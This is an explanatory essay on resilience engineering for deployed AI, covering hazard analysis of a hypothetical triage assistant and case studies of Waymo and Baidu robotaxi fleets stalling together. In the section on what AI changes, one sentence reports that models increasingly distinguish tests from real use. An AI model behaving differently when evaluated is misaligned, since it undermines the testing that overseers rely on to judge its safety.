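# Resilience engineering for deployed AI systems: planning for failures and their spread through society

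## What it means to plan for failure

Resilience engineering is the study of how systems keep working, fail safely and recover when something happens that their designers did not plan for. Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and Nancy Leveson, safety researchers in fields such as aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power, edited its founding volume in 2006. In *Resilience Engineering and Indicators of Resilience*, Herrera (2016) found that the field's vocabulary was commonly used in nuclear power, transport, electricity supply and health care. These ideas also apply to AI systems that people already depend on.

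An emergency department might use an AI assistant at its front desk to help sort patients. A nurse enters each patient's complaint and vital signs, and the assistant suggests an urgency level from 1 (treat at once) to 5 (can wait). One morning it gives a 4 to a woman whose nausea and tiredness are signs of a heart attack. On another day the network drops, and nurses who have relied on the assistant for a year have to sort patients without it. Then a coach crash brings in forty people within half an hour, and nobody has time to read a suggestion before accepting it. The assistant's test scores are little help in predicting how any of these days will end, because that depends on whether someone notices the trouble and whether the people who take over still know how to do the job.

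### Reliability, robustness and resilience

Reliability is how consistently a system performs its specified function over time. Engineers measure it by a failure rate or by the mean time between failures. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) applies such measures to AI services, using status data from platforms such as OpenAI's. An assistant that is up 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year, which a hospital can plan around. But an outage log doesn't record silent degradation, in which a service stays available while its answers get worse. An assistant that always replies within a second but rates every elderly patient with sepsis too low is dangerous, even though it is reliable by these measures. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues,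 2009) lists confusing reliability with safety among the main weaknesses of earlier accident theories.

Robustness is the ability to withstand disturbances the designers foresaw, such as a misspelt drug name or a missing blood-pressure reading. Resilience is the broader ability to absorb a disturbance, keep essential functions going, recover and adapt, even if nobody foresaw the disturbance. It depends largely on two arrangements, graceful degradation and fallbacks. Graceful degradation is a planned move to reduced but safe service when part of a system fails. For example, the assistant might stop suggesting levels and only flag dangerous vital signs. A fallback takes over when the AI system cannot continue, and can be a person, a simpler system or a safe stop. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025), in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, point out that a fallback has to work under real operating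 pressure, when time is short and the person best able to help may be busy.

Researchers use the word resilience to mean different things. Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience*, sorted the technical uses into rebound, robustness, graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability. Rebound is the return to normal after a shock, as when engineers restore the crashed assistant in ten minutes. Many writers use resilience as another word for robustness. Graceful extensibility is the opposite of brittleness, meaning that the system adapts when a surprise pushes it past its normal limits. Sustained adaptability is a whole network's capacity to keep adapting as conditions change over the years.

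Spending on one of these kinds of resilience can weaken another. The Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts* gives the example of composite power poles, which are more robust than wooden ones but are more expensive and make recovery after damage harder. Similarly, a hospital that closely integrates its assistant with patient records to reduce typing errors may find it slower to go back to paper.

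Graceful extensibility is the sense that matters most for surprises. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2016) argues that every system has finite resources and therefore a limit to what it can handle. A brittle system collapses quickly once events push it past that limit. The quantity to measure is saturation, which is how much of its capacity to respond a system has already used on current events and how little remains for the next one. An emergency room shows graceful extensibility when, after a mass-casualty event, it brings in new resources and changes its priorities as well as speeding up its usual routine. Woods describes three ways this ability breaks down. Responses can lag behind events until nothing is left to deploy. Groups can work at cross-purposes, each meeting its own goal at the expense of the whole. People can also keep using an old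 approach after the evidence shows it no longer works, as happened at NASA before the loss of the shuttle Columbia, when production pressure led managers to discount signs of danger.

In *Resilience is a Verb* (2018), Woods explains why well-run systems still surprise their owners. Tuning a system to be faster and cheaper under expected conditions makes it more brittle under unexpected ones, so average performance improves while large collapses make up a greater share of failures. Staff normally compensate by improvising around small breakdowns, and they do it so smoothly that distant managers see no need for it. When something does go badly wrong, the same managers tend to blame staff for departing from the plan and to tighten the rules, which takes away the initiative that had been preventing worse failures. A hospital that halves its triage staff because an AI assistant speeds up work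 on ordinary days has traded resilience for efficiency in this way, whether or not anyone there sees it as a trade.

Hollnagel (2010), in *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?*, treats resilience as something an organisation does, and breaks it into four abilities that can be checked: responding, monitoring, learning and anticipating. For the hospital, responding means that a named person can switch the assistant off and that the nurses can carry on without it. Monitoring means watching for signs that come before harm, such as a sudden change in how often nurses override the suggestions. Learning covers ordinary good days and near misses as well as accidents, because accidents are too rare to teach much. Anticipating means asking how a new virus, a new law or the vendor's next model would affect the whole arrangement. Hollnagel writes that very few organisations put serious effort into anticipating.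 He rates each ability separately, from "excellent" down to "missing", and the right balance depends on the work. A fire brigade, for example, needs to be better at responding than at anticipating.

Hollnagel also claims that a resilient organisation is automatically a safe one, because when more things go right, fewer can go wrong. This is true only if the number of attempts stays fixed. Suppose the assistant misjudges 1% of 50,000 patients a year at one hospital, which is 500 people. If the vendor halves the error rate but sells the product to two hundred hospitals of the same size, it misjudges 50,000 people a year. Leveson (2020) raises a different objection in *Safety III*. Hollnagel contrasts his own approach ("Safety-II") with a "Safety-I" that he takes to be current engineering practice, but Leveson argues that Safety-I has little or no resemblance to anything safety engineers have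 done for at least 70 years.

### Why accidents happen

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the most pessimistic account after the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow (1999) attributes major accidents to two properties of a system. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another outside the planned sequence, in ways operators cannot follow at the time. The second is tight coupling, which means that the system has no slack, so trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. When a system has both, a major accident is almost inevitable in the long run, however hard people work at safety. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, though they may still be rare. Extra safeguards can add to the danger because they add complexity. Perrow's publisher cites Chernobyl, where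 tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

In the 1980s a group of researchers at Berkeley studied places where this theory predicts disaster, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and found very few accidents. They called these places high-reliability organisations and attributed their safety to constant training, spare people and equipment, close attention to small errors, and a habit of letting whoever knows most about a problem decide, whatever their rank. *High reliability organizations* (2019) cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's account of the school's premise, which is that people are not perfectly rational but a well-designed organisation can make up for their weaknesses.

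The two camps disagree about redundancy. The Berkeley group sees a second check as a way to catch what the first one missed, while Perrow sees it as one more part that can interact with the others and may hide a fault until the fault has grown. They also differ on authority. Perrow argued that complex failures call for people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling calls for drilled obedience, and that no organisation can supply both. The Berkeley researchers answered that carrier crews do supply both, by switching between rank and expertise as the pace changes. The accident record cannot settle the dispute, because twenty years without an accident would fit both the theory that accidents are rare and the theory that good organisation prevents them. Perrow did allow that air traffic control had become safer, because better organisation and technology had reduced its complexity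 and its coupling. This concession is useful to anyone who deploys AI because it shows that coupling can be changed. A triage assistant that advises a nurse with time to think is loosely coupled to what happens to the patient. If the hospital lets the same software reorder the queue by itself, it is choosing to tighten that coupling.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow is too pessimistic and that the lessons of the high-reliability school are too limited for complex, high-risk systems. Leveson's own theory treats an accident as a failure of control. Nurses, software, managers and regulators each direct some process, receive feedback about it, and act on a mental or programmed model of its state. Harm follows when these controls do not keep the system within its safety limits, which can happen even when every component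 works as specified.

### A hazard analysis of the triage assistant

A hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm, carried out before the system is used. It also provides a standard for judging operators after a failure. A failure was foreseeable if a competent analysis could have identified it with what people knew at the time.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is the older of the two methods that concern us here. The team goes through the system part by part, writes down how each part could fail and what would follow, and scores every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for frequency, and for how hard it is to detect in time. The product of the three scores sets the order of work. With invented scores, a short version for the triage assistant looks like this:

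| Failure | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested urgency too low | Treatment comes late; the patient may die | 10 | 3 | 8 | 240 |
| Suggested urgency too high | A bed goes to the wrong patient | 4 | 6 | 5 | 120 |
| Slow replies in a surge | A queue builds at the desk | 6 | 4 | 2 | 48 |
| No reply at all | Nurses triage by hand | 4 | 5 | 1 | 20 |

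The team would start with the highest-scoring failure, perhaps by requiring a nurse to fully assess any adult with chest, jaw or breathing symptoms, whatever the assistant suggests. Multiplying the ratings can mislead, though. A lethal failure that is very rare and fairly easy to spot (10 × 1 × 3) scores the same 30 as a nuisance (3 × 5 × 2), so sensible teams also look at severity on its own.

Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts with losses instead of parts. The team writes down the loss it must prevent, here death or lasting injury from lack of timely care, and the hazard that leads to it, here a patient with an urgent condition waiting longer than is safe. It then draws the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what feedback each receives. Managers set staffing and targets, the nurse can see the assistant's suggestion when assigning urgency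 levels, and the vendor changes the assistant from outside. For each control action, the team considers four ways it could be unsafe: nobody takes it when patients need it; someone takes it when it does harm; it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order; or it stops too soon or lasts too long. Finally, the team works out how each could happen.

An urgency level can stay in force too long. Suppose a man comes in with stomach pain and the assistant suggests level 3, which is correct given the readings taken at the desk. An hour later his appendix bursts, but his level is still 3 because nobody has taken new readings. The nurse believes the assistant monitors waiting patients, but it receives only what someone types in, and the managers dropped the hourly round of the waiting room after average waits fell. The FMEA table doesn't include this case because nothing broke.

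The coach crash suggests another scenario. A team that relies on the nurse to catch bad suggestions assumes the nurse has time to check them. In a surge, the nurse accepts every suggestion, so the team loses this safeguard when the injuries are least like the usual cases. By working through the scenario on paper, the team can identify what Woods calls saturation before it happens.

A good team using FMEA might also have found the out-of-date urgency level if it had charted the whole process, including the people. The two methods differ mainly in where the analyst looks. STPA's drawbacks are that it produces long lists of scenarios with no score to rank them and covers only the interactions that somebody thought to put in the diagram.

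### What AI changes

Both methods need a description of correct behaviour, and nobody can write a complete one for an AI system. The triage assistant learned its behaviour from past cases, and no document lists the inputs on which it will go wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the performance of leading systems "jagged" because a model may answer expert questions in mathematics and then miscount the objects in a picture. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a system that succeeds on hard cases will also succeed on easy ones. The report adds that testing before release has become less dependable, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. O'Reilly's *What to Do When AI Fails* (2020) argues that operators should plan for wrong results in advance, since these are an expected part of machine learning, whereas in ordinary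 software they usually count as bugs.

Copies of the same model create a further difficulty. Two hundred hospitals with the same model make the same mistake, possibly on the same night, whereas two nurses make different ones. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes many units, or a unit and its backup, fail together. If a first check misses one dangerous case in 100 and an independent second check also misses one in 100, both miss the same case once in 10,000. If the second check is another copy of the same model, with the same input, the pair may still miss one in 100, so the buyer gets almost no redundancy even if the vendor sells it as such.

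The system's errors are also hard to notice. A failed pump loses pressure and sets off an alarm, but a wrong urgency level has the same format as a right one and arrives just as fast. Human review is a weaker defence against such errors than it sounds. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians read chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Their accuracy fell when the advice was wrong, whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. In another experiment, with 199 participants, interfaces that forced people to think before accepting a recommendation reduced over-reliance, though participants liked those interfaces less. A hospital could use such interfaces to gain some safety, but its nurses would be slower and more irritated, and it would have to find out for itself how much of the benefit remains during a busy shift.

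After an AI system is updated, earlier test results may no longer apply. A hospital that tested the assistant in March may be using a different one in May under the same name. The usual precautions are a staged rollout, in which the vendor releases a change to a small share of users and widens it only if measurements stay good, and a rollback, in which the vendor returns to an earlier version after a failure. Freezing the software doesn't solve the problem, because the conditions in which it is used still change. O'Reilly describes how an unchanged model's accuracy tends to decay as new data drift away from the data it learned from, a worry that the sudden changes of the 2020 pandemic had made acute. Someone therefore has to keep measuring the answers for as long as the system is in use.

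### Societal alignment and the spread of harm

A team using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) begins by listing the losses it wants to prevent, and whoever writes the list decides whose losses count. A hospital's list will include losses to its own patients but may leave out losses to ambulance crews, a nearby clinic and other hospitals' patients.

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes between direct and social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever the harm to others, and socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In one of the paper's examples, a developer wants a résumé screener free of racial bias and removes race from the data, but the system infers race from names and addresses. This is a failure of direct alignment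 because the developer did not get what he wanted. In another example, a social network's recommendation model increases engagement as intended but also increases political polarisation, and the operator carries on after finding out. The system has done its assigned job, so this is a failure of social alignment. If the polarisation had dismayed the operator, it would be a failure of direct alignment, because the goal he gave the model was too narrow.

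Societal alignment is the fit between what a deployed system does and the interests of everyone it affects, not only its user or operator. Outsiders may still bear some burden, provided someone weighs it in the way society would choose. Society has no single set of preferences, as Korinek and Balwit concede, citing Arrow's proof that no method short of dictatorship turns individual preferences into a complete and rational social ranking. They settle for a partial ranking, built from choices on which nearly everyone agrees, such as saving lives. That is enough for much of the work of planning for failure. People may disagree about how a hospital should rank two moderately ill patients, but hardly anyone thinks it should shorten its own queue by sending doubtful cases to a clinic that cannot treat them.

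Societal spread occurs when harm, cost or distrust passes from a failed system to people and institutions that did not operate it. It can take four routes, and a failure of the triage assistant could spread by all of them.

Failures spread most mechanically through shared components. If many hospitals rent the same model from the same cloud provider, one fault reaches all of them, including the neighbours that would normally take a hospital's overflow. Woods describes similar failures on a smaller scale, when outages in airlines' computer systems left them unable to manage their flights and caused major losses.

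A failure can also spread through overloaded responders. When the assistant rates too many patients as urgent, it burdens ambulance crews, specialists and patients with other complaints, none of whom chose to use it. Responders who are already at capacity pass the delay on. Societal resilience, the ability of institutions and infrastructure to resist, absorb and recover from harms that AI causes, depends a good deal on how much spare capacity these responders have.

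The spread of corrupted information is harder to notice. The wrong urgency levels go into patient records, and from there into insurance decisions, public-health statistics and perhaps the training data of the next model. Restoring the old software leaves those entries in place. Someone has to trace and correct them, which is possible only if the hospital recorded which software version produced each suggestion.

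Distrust can spread between systems that have no technical connection. After a widely reported death, patients may stay away from a hospital whose assistant works well, or from one that has no assistant, and nurses may start to ignore good suggestions along with bad ones. Distrust can lead to backlash, a public, legal or political reaction that restricts a system, its operator or its whole industry. Some of that reaction may be justified, but it can affect competitors who planned carefully as well as the operator who did not, so each operator has an interest in how the others prepare for failure.

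## Robotaxi fleets that stopped together: San Francisco and Wuhan

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software, with remote staff who help when the software cannot decide what to do next. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, leads the American market. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) notes that Waymo deploys its cars only in fleets. The cars in a city share software and remote staff, which exposes them to common-cause failure. A power cut stopped many of Waymo's cars in San Francisco in December 2025. Three months later, more than 100 cars belonging to the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan in one evening.

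### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On the last Saturday before Christmas, a fire at a substation of PG&E, the local power company, cut power to about a third of San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark along the main roads, and police officers had to direct traffic. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out mobile networks and that Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city.

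Waymo gave its account three days later in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. It designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle halts and then crosses in turn. Sometimes a car first sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it should go. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, and says they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they also sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, some in the middle of a junction.

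Michele Riva, an AI engineer, was riding home when the power failed. He told *Fortune* that his robotaxi kept going through quieter streets, then stopped without warning at a busy junction a minute from his destination. *Fast Company* later studied hundreds of pages of public records from San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix. Six Waymos blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven more closed a road at Alamo Square, according to GSMinfo's Ukrainian summary of the investigation, *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, counts at least three cars that directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others obstructed firefighters heading for two fires, including the one at the substation.

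Dispatchers at the city's Department of Emergency Management called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of nearly three hours. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold, a city spokesperson told *Fast Company* (cited in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows*). Calls to 911 rose by 40% on the same day.

Waymo writes that it paused its service while officials were urging residents to stay off the streets. According to GSMinfo's summary, the mayor, Daniel Lurie, couldn't get through at first either, and then messaged Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, to demand a halt. Both accounts can be true, but in GSMinfo's, the decision to stop the fleet depended on the mayor being able to reach an executive by text. Waymo then told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in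 waves. It resumed service a day later.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) cites Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. SFCTA refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo had only about 1,000 in the city, so that figure must count stops, including repeat stops by some cars. In at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve the car manually, and first responders moved at least two of those cars.

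The cars made 7,000 successful crossings and 1,600 long stops. If every long stop happened at a dark signal, roughly one attempt in five went badly. The true share is probably lower, since some cars were just stuck in traffic. One driver who froze at every fifth dark junction would be a nuisance to the people behind, but a thousand cars doing it on the same day blocked fire engines.

### How the queue grew

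Waymo has declined to disclose how many remote assistants it has for each car, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that 800 cars are on the road and 70 assistants are on duty, each taking one minute to handle a request. On an ordinary day the requests are independent. One car meets a badly parked lorry, and another, across town, meets a confusing road sign. If each car sends one request an hour, the fleet sends about 13 a minute, typically varying by about four in either direction. Seventy assistants are far more than the company needs for this, and a manager could cut the team to 25 and see hardly any delay for months.

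In a blackout, every car meets one dark signal after another. If each car now sends a request every five minutes, 160 requests arrive each minute and the assistants answer 70, so the backlog grows by 90 a minute. After ten minutes, 900 requests are waiting.

That is more than the number of cars, because the subtraction assumes that a stuck car keeps sending new requests as if it were still driving. If a waiting car sends nothing new, about 390 cars are stopped after ten minutes, and the number levels off at 450. The 350 cars still moving at that point send 70 requests a minute, which is as many as the assistants can answer, and each stopped car waits more than six minutes. Over half the fleet is blocking the road, even though every car and assistant is working as intended.

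The company could solve this by adding assistants or cutting requests. In the example, 140 assistants would be just about enough. The original 70 would also be just about enough if the cars crossed most dark signals without confirmation and each sent one request every twelve minutes. Waymo chose to cut requests, which is much cheaper.

The order in which assistants answer also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. He points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. An assistant wastes time by helping a car that is still trapped behind another robotaxi. Smith had also seen poor methods across the industry for sorting and assigning requests when they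 exceed capacity, and he warns that these can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone.

He also speculates that mobile networks may have been down, in which case the cars could not have received help however many assistants were on duty. Another possibility he raises is that the assistants sent advice that the cars' own software rejected. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. Whether the problem was the backlog or the network, the blackout was a common cause, since it made the cars need help and also made help slow or impossible to get.

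### When stopping is safe

When a driverless car cannot finish its trip, it should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the standard for levels of driving automation, defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A car with a failing sensor on a quiet street can pull in to the kerb and switch on its hazard lights, which removes most of the danger.

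Smith has argued for four years that a stop should have to meet some minimum requirement before it counts as a minimal risk condition. Otherwise, a company could apply the term to a halt in the middle of a junction. He connects this to how the standard classifies cars. A level 4 car handles its own emergencies within the conditions it was designed for, while a level 3 car needs a human ready to take over. If a car waiting for remote help keeps moving safely or reaches a proper minimal risk condition, Smith would call it level 4. If it pauses in a live traffic lane, which a human driver would not do, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label. That label would be awkward for Waymo, whose passenger service runs with nobody in the driver's seat.

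Stopping can be a good choice for one car but do harm when many cars do the same. One stopped car is unlikely to hurt anyone, and other drivers can go round it, but hundreds hold up ambulances, buses and the tow trucks sent to remove them. The harm from each further stop therefore depends on how many cars have already stopped. No single car can take that into account, so somebody has to plan a fallback for the whole fleet. For example, a company could stop accepting rides as soon as lights fail across a district, and send its empty cars to the kerb while they can still reach it. Waymo did something similar on 20 December, but only after the streets had jammed.

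The confirmation checks are defensible because a wrong decision to cross a dark junction full of pedestrians could kill someone, while a needless wait usually delays other people by a few minutes. With a handful of cars, caution is the better choice. The trade-off changes as the fleet grows, which Waymo acknowledged when it wrote that it was refining the checks to match its current scale.

### Whether Waymo could have foreseen it

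Smith cites two sources as evidence that the failure was foreseeable. In late 2024 an advisory committee of the US Department of Transportation, since disbanded, recommended scenario planning, emergency plans and an analysis of how resilient transport systems are. That advice was so general that a company could have followed it without considering dark traffic lights. Smith and his co-author Matt Wansley were much more specific, calling for emergency planning that covers loss of communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews, and roads obstructed by automated vehicles. Apart from the dark traffic lights, their list closely matches what went wrong.

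A second article in Fortune (2025) recounts that San Francisco's transport and fire chiefs also warned about robotaxis in the months before California's Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's commercial service. They flagged dozens of reports of the cars stopping and blocking traffic, and worried about the kind of emergency in which the cars later got in the way.

The failure was foreseeable. Smaller outages had shown Waymo that its cars send requests to remote assistants when traffic signals are dark, and the company knew how fast its fleet was growing. A team using System-Theoretic Process Analysis would have asked what happens when an assistant answers too late, and could have estimated the total number of requests in a few minutes by multiplying the requests per car by the number of cars. San Francisco is also in earthquake country, so planners should expect worse than one burnt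 substation. Waymo's best defence is the scale of the event, since the city advised residents to stay at home and the same checks had worked in smaller outages.

Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters in a report carried by the Cyprus Mail that the blackout was "just a shot across the bow" and that an earthquake would have been a problem. The same report quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, who wants the government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Both think operators should need more permits once their fleets pass a certain size. The permit question is part of a wider dispute about proof before deployment.

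### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

At about 9 p.m., police in Wuhan began receiving reports that robotaxis from Apollo Go, Baidu's service, had stopped in the road. More than 100 stopped, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*, and Baidu ran only a few hundred in the city. It was the first reported mass shutdown of robotaxis in China. Police said nobody was hurt.

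Some of the cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but several passengers were afraid to get out. One read on the screen that staff should arrive in five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed the SOS button, heard that staff were on their way, and eventually got out without help. Other passengers were inside for nearly two hours, according to local media reports cited by Reuters in The Standard.

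The police statement is the firmest public evidence about the cause, but it gives only a preliminary finding of "system malfunction". That could mean a software fault, a broken connection or a failed central server. The police did not mention a power cut or any other outside event, which suggests but doesn't prove that the fault was in Baidu's own systems. The investigation was still open, and Baidu did not comment at first.

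If that is right, Wuhan is more worrying in one respect, because a fault inside an operator's systems may give the city no warning until passengers start calling the police. The San Francisco blackout was obvious, so city officials could start reacting before they knew about the cars. The cars in Wuhan also stopped in worse places. Stopping in the middle lane of a fast road protects neither the passenger nor the drivers behind, so it would fail any sensible minimum standard of the kind Smith proposes.

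In both cities, it would have helped if the cars could pull over safely on their own when they lost their connection or waited too long for a remote assistant's answer. But an elevated road may have no shoulder, and a fault in the driving software itself could also prevent a car from pulling over.

### Which of Waymo's corrections held

Waymo was slow to explain what had happened. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company gave regulators no count of the stalled cars and no timeline at a state hearing on 9 January 2026. At a city hearing on 2 March, Waymo's representatives apologised but would not tell supervisors how long the cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had per car, or when it would expand its capacity to respond.

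Waymo says it can now send an instruction to the whole fleet in a regional outage, so that cars cross dark junctions without contacting an assistant, which removes the requests that caused the queue. This works only if someone at Waymo recognises the outage in time and the instruction reaches the cars, which a failed mobile network could prevent. The company has also set up a system for ranking urgent problems. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, said that Waymo now keeps a line of communication open for large events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. So far the evidence for the dark-signal fix is the company's own description, and only another large blackout would really test it.

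Reports on communication with emergency services were less encouraging. Around the time of the hearing, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) describes how a police officer got in and moved the car because no remote agent had done so. At a later meeting with federal regulators, Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's emergency department, spoke of "backsliding" on problems that had been improving. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* relays her remark from *WIRED*.

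In May, Waymo suspended service in six cities after its cars drove into flooded roads, and it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles. For a company like Waymo, a recall is mostly a software update. Even after the update, another car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

On 4 July, robotaxis in San Francisco stalled in traffic lanes among the crowds after the fireworks, this time without a power failure. Shuttle buses were stuck in the same congestion. Some robotaxis ran out of charge, and tow trucks took hours to get through the traffic to them, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reported that another Waymo caught fire after driving over a lit firework. The congestion hampered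 physical retrieval, the last fallback, just as the blackout had overwhelmed remote assistance.

Lurie responded by asking the state for standards on robotaxis during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Later that month, Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) reported a proposal for federal standards to keep the cars from blocking first responders. Without waiting for state or federal standards, the city closed part of the northern waterfront to robotaxis from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. during Fleet Week, a naval festival in October, and let human taxi drivers in.

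The clearest example of a failed fix involved freeway driving. In April and May, Waymo's software failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California. The company took its cars off freeways in four metropolitan areas, then recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. By September it was confident enough in the fix to start freeway rides in Austin. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. These dates come from a spokesman for California's Department of Motor Vehicles quoted in *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), an article in the Bulgarian newspaper Сега.

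On 11 November the department banned Waymo from every freeway in the state, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the new incidents happened after corrective actions had been taken in response to the May incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban will remain until Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work. Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

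Heavy rain reached San Francisco the following week. On 18 November, Waymo had already reduced its fleet and was watching the forecast when cars got stuck on flooded streets. It paused service at about 11 a.m. and resumed the next morning, according to World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務*, which cites the *San Francisco Chronicle*. On 23 November, after several days of talks with the city, it parked the fleet at 4 a.m., before a storm and unusually high tides arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*. It also parked its cars in Los Angeles during a storm on 1 December.

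Waymo's cars entered floods and construction zones again after the company had announced software fixes for both. The fixes may still have helped, since nobody outside the company knows how many closures the cars handled correctly in between. But a fix aimed at one incident may not cover the next variation of it, and the testing before each return to service did not catch what the fixes had missed.

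Taking cars off the road has worked better because a car in a depot blocks nobody. The November pauses also show some learning, since the company had previously stopped service after cars were stuck and now stopped it before the rain. But a pause requires advance warning, which forecasters can give days before a storm but nobody can give for a substation fire or an earthquake. A pause also removes transport when people may need it most. The Los Angeles Times' *As storm pounds L.A., businesses scramble to adapt* (2026) reports that Uber, whose cars have human drivers, offered free rides to and from shelters during the December storm. If robotaxis ever replace most human-driven taxis, a city will need some other way of getting people to those shelters. Smith and Wansley had this problem in mind when they included mass dependence on automated vehicles in their list.

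### What emergency services pay

After Waymo removed the human safety monitors from its cars in San Francisco in June 2024, complaints about unplanned stops rose so much that the city's transport agency created a new category for them. Wilkins writes that calls from the agency's traffic centre to Waymo to resolve these stops have averaged about 20 minutes. Police officers in Austin have learnt to knock on the window of an empty car to make it contact support.

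On an ordinary day, these incidents take little staff time. San Francisco's emergency department records dozens a month, and if each took 20 minutes, three dozen would take 12 hours, which a large city can absorb. The burden is much greater in an emergency, when the same dispatchers are short of time and, as Carroll has warned, calls about stuck cars can delay the answer to someone whose life is in danger.

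City officials and Waymo agreed at the March hearing that the company relies too much on first responders to move its cars. Smith says cities such as San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" the development and operation of automated vehicles. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. This is useful, but it also makes public employees part of a private company's recovery plan. Koopman accepts that the benefits of robotaxis may outweigh these burdens, as long as people recognise that the burdens exist.

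### The safety record

The safety benefits of robotaxis could be large. Streetsblog New York City's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) cites company data showing that Waymo's cars are involved in 92% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. Waymo calculates such figures by comparing its cars' crashes per mile with federal data on average drivers in the same cities. An earlier analysis covered 22 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco, and compared crashes that led to a police report, an injury or an inflated airbag. *Waymo Spotlights Safety Record* explains that the company considers these crashes more informative than minor bumps.

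Streetsblog objects that the cities themselves have not become safer. In San Francisco, traffic injuries rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths from 26 to 27. This is weak evidence against Waymo. If robotaxis drove a hypothetical 2% of a city's miles and caused 92% fewer injuries on them, the annual total would fall by about 53, which is no more than the variation expected by chance.

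A better criticism, made by the transport journalist David Zipper in the same article, is that robotaxis may lead people to take many more car trips, or to give up public transport, which is safer still. Total harm could then rise even if each mile is safer. Nearly half of the 121 million miles that Waymo drove in California over 18 months had no passenger, according to Hatlestad (2026), in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, an opinion piece by a climate campaigner. Counting only the miles with a passenger would roughly double Waymo's injury rate, from 8% of the human rate to 16%. That correction is rough, and Waymo's rate would still be far below the human rate.

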